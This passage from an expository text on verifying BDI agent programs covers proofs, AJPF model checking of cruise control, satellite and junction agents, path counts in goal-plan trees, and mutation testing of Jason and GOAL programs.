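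- It picked up rubbish and had nowhere to take it, because there was no bin for plan 3 to choose.

The robot also recovered once by luck, when an estimate became −1. The software happened to use −1 as its code for "unknown", so the robot sensed the location again and corrected the mistake.

The failure that occurs when there is no bin reveals a gap in the proof. Winikoff showed that the robot's actions reduce M, but not that the robot always has an action to take. Checking the seven plans case by case shows that it does if there is at least one bin. The endless loop contradicts the claim that picking up rubbish lowers M, which is true only if there is rubbish to pick up. The aborted run violates the assumption that estimates are never negative.

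When the robot stops with rubbish left, however, the fault is in the specification, not the proof. M has reached zero and the robot has achieved its goal as written, but that goal mentions only the robot's load and its estimates. Winikoff says that the goal should be a grid without rubbish. Jensen's proof about the block-fetching agent has the same weakness, because it shows only that the agent eventually *believes* it has collected the block.

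Setting every estimate to "unknown" at the start would remove the initial wrong estimates, but new ones could arise whenever a sensor misreads, the gripper slips or somebody drops litter on a clean location. Winikoff lists further unstated assumptions in the proof, including that the robot never breaks down, that nothing blocks its path and that the world really is a grid.

Such assumptions can go unnoticed for decades in well-known proofs. Winikoff cites binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly computing the midpoint between two positions. Programmers relied for years on a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley, among others, had proved correct. It later failed in Sun's Java library for very long lists, because the sum of the two positions exceeded the largest number the program could store. When Bentley wrote, computer memories were too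 small to hold such a list.

### "Eventually succeeds" is too strong and too weak

The usual way to specify a goal is to require that the agent eventually achieves it. For many agents this is too strong. If a fallen shelf blocks the only way to some of the rubbish, no program can clear it, so nobody can prove that this robot will. Winikoff wants to require success only where success is possible, and writes this in dynamic logic:

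```
(I ∧ ∃A ∈ 𝒜*. [A]G)  ⇒  [P]G
```

I stands for the assumptions about the initial state, 𝒜* for all sequences of the available actions, G for the goal and P for the robot's program. If the assumptions hold and some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, then the program must achieve it. This condition depends on what is possible from the initial state, so the program still fails if the robot wastes its fuel and can no longer reach a goal that was achievable at the start.

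Winikoff acknowledges that the formula is not quite right. Suppose a large prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. One of the agent's possible actions wins the prize, so the formula requires the agent to win it, although the agent can't know which door to open. Winikoff thinks a corrected formula would have to represent the information available to the agent. For example, it could require success only if a single course of action would work in every situation that the agent can't tell apart from the real one. No single course of action would do this for the two doors, so the agent could lose without violating the specification.

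In standard dynamic logic, [P]G is also true if P never finishes, because there is then no final state in which G could be false. A robot in an endless loop would therefore satisfy the formula, so a separate proof, using the measure M, has to show that the program stops.

"Eventually" is also too weak, because it would allow the robot to take a century. Winikoff points out that a fixed time limit would not help much, since a reasonable time depends on how much rubbish there is and where it lies. He suggests requiring the robot's cost to be at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost for the same starting position. He leaves open how much harder such specifications are to verify.

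A progress measure gives a rough limit on the number of actions. Since M falls by at least 0.5 with every two actions, the robot needs at most four actions for each unit of M at the start. In the example with two locations, the limit is 32 actions, though the robot stops after ten. The measure does not limit the distance travelled, because a single move may cross the whole grid. To study distance, Winikoff ran the robot from all 57,344 starting positions within set limits on a grid of four locations, with at least one bin and every estimate set to "unknown". It travelled 6.2 steps on average and 26 in the worst case, in which it could carry only one unit and the three locations without a bin were full of rubbish. Jensen's use of fairness gives no limit, since any number of useless turns may come before the useful one.

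### What a machine-checked proof would add

Winikoff deliberately gave an informal proof, which he considered more typical of common practice. He noted that agent languages in real use usually lack tools for checking formal proofs. Supporters of proof assistants can fairly reply that a machine-checked proof would have exposed several gaps in his. In Isabelle, proving that the robot moves to a bin would require the premise that a bin exists, and proving that picking up rubbish lowers M would require a premise ensuring that there is rubbish to pick up. The proof's writer would have to add both premises to the theorem, where others could question them.

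A proof assistant requires only the premises that the theorem needs. If the theorem is about the robot's estimates, Isabelle would accept it even for a robot that wrongly believes a dirty location is clean. The proof would need a premise ruling out such false beliefs only if someone first restated the goal in terms of the actual rubbish rather than the robot's estimates.

Other assumptions are built into the definitions, not stated as premises. Winikoff's definition of picking up subtracts the same amount from the real rubbish and from the estimate, which assumes that the gripper never slips. In Jensen's framework, only the agent's own actions can change its beliefs. A machine-checked proof has to contain these assumptions somewhere, but readers still have to recognise them among thousands of lines.

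A second advantage of proof is that it can cover grids of every size. Winikoff's argument does not depend on the number of locations, the amount of rubbish or how much the robot can carry, whereas an exhaustive search has to fix all three and start again for each combination. The argument also works whichever suitable location the robot chooses, so a programmer can make the robot go to the nearest one, which Winikoff tried as an improvement, without changing the proof.

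Changing the conditions of the plans is riskier. In another of Winikoff's improvements, the robot keeps collecting until it is full, so plans 1c and 2 apply whenever it has room for more. If it is at a clean bin with one unit in its hands and room for another, plan 1c lets it go to a location with rubbish without emptying its hands first. There, it may follow plan 3 and return to the bin without picking anything up, and it could repeat this forever. The claim that it never moves twice in a row is now false, unless the interpreter always takes the first applicable plan in the written order.

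This doesn't refute Winikoff's proof, which covers only the original program, but a programmer who made the change might easily assume that the proof still applied. If the proof were in Isabelle, rerunning it on the new plans would fail at the step that no longer holds, whereas with a proof on paper, somebody has to notice the problem.

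## Model checking the decisions an agent can take

When a programmer changes the waste robot's plans, somebody has to find a new proof, whereas a model checker needs only the new program and the property. It explores every reachable state of a finite system, looking for a run that breaks the property. If it finds one, it prints it as a counterexample. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds for every run.

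In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) prefer model checking to testing because it gives a definite answer, and to theorem proving because it is automatic and doesn't usually need a specialist. However, model checking takes a lot of computing time and memory.

### Running the program on every input

Most model checkers examine a description written in their own input language. In 2003 Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and colleagues therefore translated a restricted version of AgentSpeak into the language of Spin, a widely used model checker. Every other agent language would have needed its own translation, and Dennis and colleagues call such translation tedious and error-prone. If the translation contains a mistake, the checker examines a different program from the one that runs.

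Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this step by executing the agent program itself. The program is usually in Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak. A Java interpreter runs the Gwendolen program and keeps its beliefs, goals and intentions in a standard form that AJPF can inspect. The interpreter in turn runs on Java PathFinder, a special version of the software that executes Java programs, which can save a state and return to it later. A check works as follows:

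1. The developer lists the perceptions and messages that the agent can receive.
2. AJPF starts the agent. Whenever the agent acts, a simple artificial environment chooses at random which of these inputs arrive next.
3. Java PathFinder doesn't settle for one random choice. It splits the run into a separate branch for each possible set of inputs.
4. Along each branch, AJPF compares the agent's state with the property. The interpreter's designer decides at which points in the agent's reasoning this happens.
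5. When a branch ends or returns to a known state, Java PathFinder goes back to the last state with an untried branch.
6. The check stops when a branch breaks the property or when no branches are left.

All this happens before the agent goes into service, so, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, it doesn't slow the agent down.

### A formula and a counterexample

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used AJPF on a cruise control agent for a car. The agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit, and it can receive four perceptions: `safe` (the car in front is far enough away), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Each may be present or absent, which makes 16 possible sets. One of the agent's plans responds to the driver's foot on the accelerator:

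```
+driver_accelerates : {B safe, ~B driver_brakes, B driver_accelerates}
    <- perf(accelerate)
```

They verified this property:

```
□ ( A_car accelerate → B_car safe )
```

The box means "at every moment", `A` stands for the agent's last action and `B` for its beliefs. The formula therefore means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The language also has operators for goals, for intentions (goals for which the agent has already selected a plan) and for facts in the artificial environment, and a diamond (◇) for "eventually".

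Suppose the programmer had left `B safe` out of the plan's condition. AJPF could then report this run:

1. The agent starts with the goal of reaching the speed limit and no beliefs.
2. The environment supplies `driver_accelerates` and nothing else.
3. The plan for reaching the speed limit has to wait, because it requires `safe` and an inactive driver.
4. The new belief triggers the faulty plan, whose shortened condition holds.
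5. The agent accelerates without believing `safe`, so the formula is false.

A tester would find this fault only by pressing the accelerator when the car was already too close to the one in front. AJPF checks this case because it is one of the 16 sets. It also checks the case where the driver accelerates and brakes at once, which looks absurd but could happen if a sensor failed.

`A_car accelerate` remains true until another action changes the environment. If the car accelerated safely and the gap then shrank, the formula could be false for a moment before the agent braked. Dennis and colleagues report that the formula holds, so AJPF presumably doesn't check the agent at that moment.

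### Satellites moving into formation

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous movement. Dennis and colleagues had built one in which Gwendolen agents controlled satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If the pressure drops, the agent can switch to the other line. Conventional control software calculates the route and steers, and a separate layer turns its measurements into beliefs such as "the x thruster is broken". The agent's possible inputs were easy to list because they could be read directly from this layer's code.

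The team had already tested the agents in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where people pushed the satellites off course. Model checking still exposed situations that the plans didn't handle properly. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster broke again just after the agent had repaired it. The team added plans for these cases.

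The final program passed the following checks, among others, on a laptop:

| Property | Inputs that may or may not arrive | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2 | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, if only the x thruster can break and repairs always work | 4 | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| If any thruster can break, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or believes a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
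| The leader eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The first three results assume that the control software eventually supplies a route when asked, and that following the route eventually leads the agent to believe it has arrived. The last two assume that every satellite eventually answers the leader. The formulas include these assumptions as premises, so an engineer can see and question them. The choice of inputs also limits the results. For example, the checks don't cover corrupted messages or malicious satellites. They also treat reasoning as instantaneous, so nothing new can happen while an agent is choosing a plan.

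### A vehicle at a road junction

Gwendolen agents have also controlled road vehicles, as in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), the agents decide when to join or leave a convoy and what to do in an emergency. That study used AJPF because certification should rest on the program in the vehicle, not on a model derived from it. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) also used AJPF, to check an agent that decides which location a robot inspects next.

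In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) programmed three of the 14 junction rules in the UK Highway Code. These rules require drivers to watch for other road users and wait for a safe gap, to stop at a stop sign, and to give way at a give-way sign. They represented the junction as a grid of nine cells. The environment randomly determines which sign is present, whether somebody is crossing and whether there is a gap.

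The AJPF model checker verified 12 properties of the agent. One is that the vehicle enters the junction only if it doesn't believe there is a road user in the cell it is watching. Each check explored 703 new states and took between six and ten seconds. The agent doesn't steer the vehicle, control its speed or avoid collisions, so the results cover only the agent's decisions about the three rules.

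Alves and colleagues also built a separate model of the junction in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, and verified 18 properties of it, each in at most a hundredth of a second. One property is that the vehicle has not entered the junction while somebody is crossing. This is a stronger claim than the one about beliefs because it concerns the road users themselves, but it was verified only for the UPPAAL model. The two checks are independent, and nobody proved that the Gwendolen program behaves like the model. The researchers also chose the model's time limits themselves, because the Highway Code doesn't specify how long a driver should look or wait.

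The environment used with AJPF assumes that the junction will be free at some point. While the vehicle waits, the random choices continue in a way that is supposed to ensure this, so the cases don't include a road that stays busy all day. Unlike the assumptions about the satellites, this one is in the environment's code, and someone who reads only the formulas won't notice it.

### When the formula is wrong

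A model checker can also report success because the formula doesn't express what its author meant. Alves and colleagues describe one of their 12 properties roughly as follows: when the vehicle believes there is a sign and it has stopped, it always has the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171. The printed formula has no "always" in front of the whole statement, so its condition applies only to the first state of each run. The vehicle hasn't stopped at that point, which makes the formula true whatever the program does later.

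Adding the missing "always" would make the property false. At a give-way sign, the program also records that the vehicle has stopped, but it adopts a different goal, to enter under rules 170 and 172. The program may be behaving as intended, but the check gives no evidence of this.

The satellite study has a similar slip. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. Their printed formula only requires that a satellite assigned to the left isn't also assigned to both the middle and the right, so a leader that assigned it to the left and the middle would pass. These mistakes may be only in the printed formulas and not in the ones the researchers ran, but AJPF would have reported no error in either case. A simple precaution is to put a deliberate fault into the program and see whether the check fails.

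### Checking beliefs instead of the world

The usual way to express safety is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, so that the requirement is about what the agent believes. They object that nobody can model the world perfectly, as noted earlier, and that a detailed model buries its assumptions in code, where even the modellers may overlook them. They prefer to try every input the agent can receive, analyse the continuous parts separately and combine the results by logic, stating each assumption as a premise.

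The cruise control agent shows how well this can work. Sarah Loos and colleagues had already used a theorem prover for hybrid systems to prove that cars don't collide if they accelerate only when a formula for safe distance holds. Dennis and colleagues' agent also has goals and overtakes other cars, which the earlier proof didn't consider, but they verified that it still accelerates only when it believes `safe`. If that belief is always correct, the agent also follows the rule the earlier proof depends on, and nobody has to repeat the analysis of speeds and braking distances.

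They describe □B¬bad as meaning that the agent never believes something bad is happening, but the formula is stronger and requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. If its distance sensor fails, the agent may have no belief about the gap, and so believe neither that the gap is dangerous nor that it is safe. The cruise control property sensibly requires a positive belief, so an agent without information is not allowed to accelerate.

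A positive belief can still be false. Here is the formula for `safe` as Dennis and colleagues print it:

```
x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(A/2 · ε²)  <  x_l + v_l²/2B
```

The letters x and v stand for position and speed, and f and l for the following and leading cars. A is the maximum acceleration, b the weakest braking the follower can count on, B the strongest braking, and ε the reaction time.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, two metres apart. Both can brake at 5 m/s², the follower can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the reaction time is one second. The terms for braking from the current speed cancel out, and the printed formula requires a gap of only 1.4 metres, so the two-metre gap counts as safe. But if the follower now accelerates while the leader brakes, the follower covers 31 metres in the next second and the leader covers 27.5, so they collide.

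The formula omits the distance that the follower travels at its current speed before it can react. Adding ε · v_f inside the last bracket corrects this and raises the required gap to 43.4 metres. The omission may be a misprint, and the software may have used the right formula. But if it used the printed one, the agent would believe `safe`, accelerate and crash without violating the property that AJPF verified.

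Dennis and colleagues verified on a grid of nine squares that if the rescue robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. But in the printed program, the robot records that it is in a new square before it sends the command to move there. If its wheels were stuck, it could mark all nine squares as searched without leaving the first one, and then conclude that the area was empty.

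Dennis and colleagues have to assume that the robot's motors work to conclude that it will find a person who stays still. They write this as a premise that the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it really is there, which excludes the stuck wheels. Strictly, the premise is false even for a working robot, because a short time passes between recording a move and completing it. The practical remedy is to let a position sensor supply the belief. I think this example shows well why premises should be explicit. The stuck wheels are easy to overlook in the program, but a reader who sees the premise will immediately ask how the robot knows where it is.

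### State explosion

After each action, AJPF has to consider four combinations if there are two inputs that may or may not arrive, and 256 if there are eight. Two successive sets of eight inputs can arrive in 65,536 ways. Many of these lead to the same state, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which is called state explosion. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend the second satellite property in the table to failures of all three thrusters, the search became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

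AJPF is also slow for each state because it runs a Java program that in turn runs the agent program. Based on the figures from Alves and colleagues, it executed roughly 43,000 to 64,000 Java instructions for each new state. Some states need much more reasoning than others, which is why one of the satellite checks took 18 minutes for 1,381 states while another took seven minutes for 2,890.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the work:

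- *Abstraction* replaces detailed inputs with a few coarse ones. A fuel pressure of 65.3 becomes simply "working" or "broken". The check then can't reveal that somebody has set the threshold too low.
- *Compositional checking* examines one agent at a time. Dennis and colleagues showed separately that a searching robot reports any person it finds, and that a lifting robot which receives such a report eventually believes the person is free. Assuming that messages arrive, the two results give a result for the team without a search through every combination of the robots' states. The lifting robot's result needs a further assumption if it relies on its sensors to tell it when the rubble is gone.
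- *Slicing* removes plans that can't affect the property. If the cruise control agent also read out directions, a check of when it accelerates could leave those plans out. Researchers first developed this for AgentSpeak, and Dennis and colleagues were still investigating it for AJPF in 2013. It saves little when most plans can affect the property.
- *Exporting* uses AJPF once to produce a model of the program's behaviour, which a faster model checker such as Spin can then examine. This could help in cases like the junction study, where most of the work in all 12 checks went into building the same model. It doesn't remove the cost of building the model the first time.

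The largest search in these satellite and junction studies has 16,609 states. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) continues work on the problem by applying model checking to a specification language based on GOAL. But none of these remedies makes it routine to check a large agent program with dozens of independent inputs.

Probabilistic model checking addresses a different weakness, the assumption that sensors and actions are perfect. Dennis and colleagues had begun to connect AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They hoped to work out, from the reliability of the sensors and actions, how likely the agent is to avoid every state that it believes to be bad. If sensors and actions each worked 98% of the time, for example, the answer might be 97%. This would be more realistic, but the probability would still be about the agent's beliefs. To calculate the probability of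 a crash, somebody would also have to model how often the agent wrongly believes it is safe, which depends on the roads, the weather and the other drivers.

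## Testing agent programs

Model checking is difficult for an agent with dozens of independent inputs, but developers can test a program of any size. A test consists of running the program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaved correctly. For an agent, the inputs include its initial beliefs, the events that reach it and the success or failure of each action it attempts. Testers call whatever makes the judgement an *oracle*, which may be a list of expected results, a formula or a person watching a robot. The agent's own record of success is a poor oracle because an agent can achieve its goal by unacceptable means, as when a traffic controller turns every light green.

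Testers also need a test adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests has covered enough of a program. A weak criterion might require the tests to execute every line. A much stronger one requires them to cover every path, that is, every possible sequence of steps through the program from start to finish.

### Why agents are hard to test

An agent chooses each plan according to its current beliefs, so a tester has to control what the agent believes and when. When a plan fails, the agent tries another, so every step that can fail can also lead to a new course of action. Earlier actions also affect which plans can work. On the journey home, for example, the bicycle plan may not work at the bus stop because the bicycle is still at home.

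These difficulties also arise in industry. Savarimuthu and Winikoff, in *Mutation Operators for the GOAL Agent Language*, quote a report on an agent system for steel production that performed very well in all its tests. According to the report, releasing the system would still have required testing every steel recipe with every possible configuration of cooling boxes.

### Counting the runs of a small agent

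Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through a BDI program to measure how hard it is to test. They represent the program as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its actions and sub-goals. To achieve a goal, the agent must complete every step of one of that goal's plans. If a plan fails, the agent tries the goal's remaining plans in any order.

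Suppose a goal has two plans, A and B, and each consists of one action that can succeed or fail. There are six possible runs:

- A succeeds.
- A fails, then B succeeds.
- A fails, then B fails.
- The other three are the same with A and B swapped.

The goal therefore has four successful runs and two failed ones. For larger trees, let *s* be the number of ways in which each plan can succeed and *f* the number of ways in which it can fail. The number of successful runs S and failed runs F for a goal with *j* plans follows from this recurrence:

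```
S(0) = 0      S(j+1) = (j+1) · (s + f · S(j))
F(0) = 1      F(j+1) = (j+1) · f · F(j)
```

The agent has *j*+1 choices for its first plan. That plan either succeeds in one of *s* ways, or fails in one of *f* ways and leaves the agent with *j* plans. With *s* = *f* = 1, the recurrence gives S(2) = 4 and F(2) = 2, as in the list.

Now suppose a higher plan consists of an action, a sub-goal, an action, a second sub-goal and a final action, where each sub-goal is like the goal above. The plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps, in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 ways respectively, because a failure at a later step can follow any of the ways in which the earlier steps succeeded. That makes 31 ways to fail. Adding two more levels produces a tree with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions:

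| Part of the tree | Ways to succeed | Ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest plan (one action) | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest goal (two plans) | 4 | 2 |
| Middle plan (three actions, two sub-goals) | 16 | 31 |
| Middle goal | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top plan | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

If the agent gave up whenever a plan failed, the same tree would have 128 successful runs and 614 failed ones. Nearly all of the six trillion successful runs therefore come from failure handling, which surprised Winikoff and Cranefield.

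To check that a real platform behaves like their model, they programmed two small trees in JACK and made it go through every possible choice and failure. One tree was the goal with six runs. The other had two plans at the top, each with an action, a sub-goal and another action, and the recurrence predicts 64 successful and 98 failed runs for it. JACK produced exactly the predicted runs for both trees.

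Failure handling makes an agent harder to test because it adds ways to fail, but it also makes failure less likely. Suppose every action has a 5% chance of failing in a larger tree with 91 goals and three plans for each goal. Without failure handling, the agent fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time. With failure handling, it fails less than 1% of the time, although the number of possible failed runs rises from about six million to more than 10¹⁰⁷.

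### Covering every branch instead of every path

Branch coverage is a weaker criterion, which requires the tests to take each branch of the program at least once. The branches of an agent program include the choice of which plan to try first and the success or failure of each step. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, Winikoff (2016) calculated how many tests branch coverage needs. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) extends the analysis and also considers procedural programs with exception handlers, which run when something goes wrong.

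This table compares four agent programs with procedural programs that have as many statements as the agent has actions. The figures for procedural programs are the largest number of tests that any program of that size could need:

| Goals | Plans per goal | Successful paths | Tests to cover all branches (2016) | The same (2017) | Procedural program | Procedural program with 1% exception handlers |
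|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 91 | 3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 259 | 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 157 | 3 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The two sets of figures for agents differ by a factor of about two. The equations printed in 2016 do give 78 for the smallest tree, and the 2017 summary does not explain the increase. The later figures are probably more reliable because they come from a longer journal analysis. In either set, the number of tests is small enough for a developer to run.

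The number of plans per goal affects the number of tests more than the number of goals does. The program with 91 goals needs several times as many tests as the one with 259, because it has three plans per goal instead of two. Once the comparison includes a realistic share of exception handlers, the agent program needs more tests in three of the four cases and far fewer in the other. Winikoff also found that turning off failure handling does not greatly reduce the number of tests needed for branch coverage, although it enormously reduces the number of paths.

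The journey home illustrates what branch coverage misses. The train plan has four steps and can fail at any of them. The bus plan also has four steps, so it has five possible outcomes, including success. Leaving out the bicycle, there are 20 combinations of a train failure and a bus outcome. Covering every path takes all 20, but covering every branch takes only five, because each failure and each outcome has to occur only once. In at least one run, the agent must take the train, fail on the final walk home and turn to the bus plan, but the bus plan may then fail at its first step. The tests can therefore cover every branch without showing where a bus would take an agent that had already travelled most of the way.

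Branch coverage can show that each decision has worked, or failed as expected, in at least one situation, but it gives little evidence about combinations of decisions. Path coverage includes the combinations but ignores the values of variables. The agent can follow the same path whether its bicycle is at the bus stop or at home. If the test environment always lets the action "cycle home" succeed, even tests that cover every path will miss the mistake of trying to cycle home from the bus stop when the bicycle is at home.

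A tester could apply the same distinction to norms. An obligation in NPL can end up fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, so three tests would cover the outcomes of the ticket norm. But separate tests of the home-care robot's rules about smoke and falls would not reveal their conflict, which arises only when an alarm and a fall occur within a few minutes of each other.

### Unit tests, design models and evolutionary search

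A unit test examines one part of a program on its own. To test how the agent handles the goal of getting home, a developer can give it the beliefs that it is raining and a train is about to arrive, make the check on the trains fail, and see whether the agent walks to the bus stop. The developer can replace any sub-goal with a stand-in that reports success or failure as the test requires.

*Mutation Testing for Jason Agents* (Huang, Alexander and Clark, 2014) lists adequacy criteria that three research groups have proposed for such tests. Low and colleagues base their criteria on the plans and steps of BDI agents, Zhang and colleagues base theirs on plans and events, and Miller and colleagues propose criteria for the messages that agents exchange.

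Zhang and colleagues' criteria are for agents designed with Prometheus, a method in which developers describe an agent's goals, events and plans before they write the code. This description can help generate tests. If the design lists three plans for going home, a generator can search for beliefs that make each plan applicable and check that the agent then uses it. It can also search for beliefs under which no plan applies. These tests can find differences between the program and its design, but they can't find a mistake that both contain, such as the bicycle plan's missing condition.

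Winikoff and Cranefield cite work by Nguyen and colleagues that uses genetic evolution, a kind of search modelled on natural selection, to find challenging test cases. For the rubbish-collecting robot, such a search could start with random grids and score each one by how far the robot has to travel. It would keep the grids with the highest scores, combine and alter them, and repeat. This concentrates the tests on cases that are difficult according to the scoring rule, but it can miss other failures. A search for long journeys might never produce the wrong estimate that makes the robot stop early, because stopping early shortens its journey.

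### Mutation testing

Coverage shows which parts of a program the tests execute, but not whether the tests would notice a fault there. Mutation testing measures this directly:

1. The tester runs all the tests on the original program and records the results.
2. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change.
3. The tester runs the same tests on every mutant.
4. If a mutant behaves differently from the original in at least one test, the tests have "killed" it.
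5. The score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. No general method can identify all of these equivalent mutants, and people have to look for them by hand.

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble real mistakes. The other is that tests which detect small faults also detect most complicated ones.

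The rules for making changes are called mutation operators. Savarimuthu and Winikoff derived operators for GOAL from HAZOP, a method that safety engineers use to imagine what could go wrong in a chemical plant. HAZOP applies guide words such as "part of", "reverse" and "other than" to each component. Applied to a GOAL program, "part of" suggests deleting a rule or one of its actions, while "other than" suggests replacing one action with another. For example, a tool might change the first of these rules into the second:

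```
if not(goal(target(A, B))), bel(holding(C))
    then adopt(target(C, table)).
if not(goal(target(A, B))), bel(holding(C))
    then drop(target(C, table)).
```

In the original, an agent that holds a block and has no goal for where any block should go adopts the goal of putting the block on the table. The mutant replaces adopting that goal with dropping it.

Savarimuthu and Winikoff tested whether the operators produce realistic faults by comparing them with the mistakes in 36 faulty student programs. In 27 of these programs, all the mistakes involved parts of the language that the operators cover, and the operators could have produced the mistakes in 16 of the 27. Four operators accounted for 71% of the changes needed to turn a correct program into a faulty one: swapping two neighbouring rules, deleting a rule, deleting part of a condition and deleting an action.

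The operators can insert a "not" into a condition, but they can't add new rules, actions or conditions, because there would be too many possible additions. This limits the faults they can imitate, since seven of the 11 programs they could not reproduce contained unnecessary actions or conditions. The comparison only partly supports the idea that mistakes are small. While 27 of the 36 programs were within six changes of a correct one, only seven were a single change away, and one needed 22. All the programs were written for the same task, so other programs might contain a different mix of faults.

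For Jason, Huang and colleagues proposed 24 mutation operators and built 13 of them into a tool called muJason. Some operators delete a belief, a plan or a plan's condition, and others change the order of steps or the recipient of a message. In a thesis, Huang also proposes changing how the program is interpreted instead of changing its text. This would imitate a programmer who misunderstands the language, for instance by assuming that the interpreter tries plans in the written order when it does not.

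### A fault that ten tests missed

Huang and colleagues tried muJason on a robot that searches a grid row by row for garbage. The robot carries any garbage it finds to an incinerator, returns by a shortest path to where it found the garbage and continues the search. They wrote ten tests that together satisfied three of Low and colleagues' stronger coverage criteria. They used a simple oracle, under which a mutant was killed if any garbage remained when its time ran out.

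Some mutants survived. Many of them were equivalent to the original as far as this oracle could tell, but at least one contained a real fault. The original program uses this step to replace the robot's memory of where it last found garbage:

```
-+pos(last,X,Y)
```

The mutant left out the minus sign, so the robot added each new location without deleting the old ones. On its way back from the incinerator, it stopped at any place where it had ever found garbage and resumed its slow search from there. None of the ten tests happened to put an old location on the way back to a new one.

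Killing this mutant required adding a test in which one piece of garbage lay on a shortest path between the incinerator and another piece, the two pieces were in different rows, and the robot found the nearer piece first. The coverage criteria did not require this arrangement, because the program's steps are the same wherever the garbage lies.

The result also depends on the time limit for each mutant, which was just long enough for a correct robot to finish. The fault makes the robot slower, so with a much longer limit it might have collected everything and passed. One program with nine plans can't show how often coverage criteria fail, but it does show that a test suite can satisfy strong criteria and still miss a single-character fault.

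### Is it infeasible to test a whole agent?

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude from their path counts that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible as a way to establish that it is correct. Their argument has four parts:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its history, so a set of tests is adequate only if it covers every path.
2. Realistic agent programs have an enormous number of paths.
3. Nobody can run that many tests.
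4. Tests of the parts do not make up for this, because the parts may behave differently together.

Testing every path is a very demanding standard, and ordinary programs don't meet it either. By the same method of counting, a procedural program with 62 statements can have up to seven billion paths, and one with 363 statements can have more than 10⁵⁷. Most programs of a given size have far fewer paths than the maximum, but developers still often rely on procedural programs that they have not tested on every path. The dependence on history is a good reason to want more than branch coverage, but not necessarily every path, because many paths may differ in ways that don't affect the result. A tester could, for example, pair each way one plan can fail with each outcome of the next, as in the 20 runs of the train and bus plans, without combining these pairs with everything that happened earlier.

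The claim about realistic programs rests mostly on artificial trees in which every goal has the same number of plans, all of them applicable and available in any order. Real conditions rule out some of these runs. If one plan requires rain and another requires dry weather, the agent can't try both unless the weather changes. If the interpreter always tried the plans in one fixed order, the tree with 21 goals would have about 12.5 million successful runs and 42 million failed ones, instead of 24 trillion in total. At a thousand simulated runs per second, a computer could finish them in about 15 hours instead of nearly 800 years.

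However, even with a fixed order, larger programs would have too many runs to test. The tree with 91 goals would still have about 8 × 10⁴⁴ successful runs. An interpreter with a fixed order can also use plans in a different order, because a plan may become applicable only after another has failed. The counts also leave out some complications of real agents, such as sub-goals that the agent pursues in parallel. Two sub-goals of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways.

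Winikoff and Cranefield checked their conclusion against a real application, a system of BDI agents that managed business processes at Daimler. Its tree had 57 goals and was less complex than their artificial trees, because it had plans only at the lowest level. Even counting only one action per plan, they found about 10¹² successful paths and 6 × 10¹¹ failed ones. The developers had tested ten scenarios and reported that defining conditions that worked correctly in all of them was a major challenge. The path counts are good evidence that large numbers of paths occur in practice, although they come from only one application.

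Not all paths are equally likely. In the tree with 21 goals, a run without any failures has 13 actions. If each action independently fails 1% of the time, about 88% of runs have no failures, and these runs follow only 128 different paths, so a developer could test every one. Each of the remaining paths is rare, but they include the situations in which the agent has to recover from failed actions, where a mistake may do the most harm. Testers can create these situations by forcing actions to fail, as Winikoff and Cranefield did in JACK, but they still have to choose among trillions of combinations. The tree with 91 goals has about 9 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths even if no more than a tenth of the actions in each path fail.

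Testing each goal separately seems to require far fewer tests. If stand-ins replace the sub-goals, each of the 16 lowest goals in the smallest tree has six runs and each of the five higher goals has 62, so 406 unit tests would cover every path through every goal. These would be enough if a sub-goal affected the rest of the program only by succeeding or failing, but it can also move the agent, drain its battery or change its beliefs. For example, a stand-in for the failed train plan would return failure without moving the agent to the station, so the test of the next plan would start in the wrong place.

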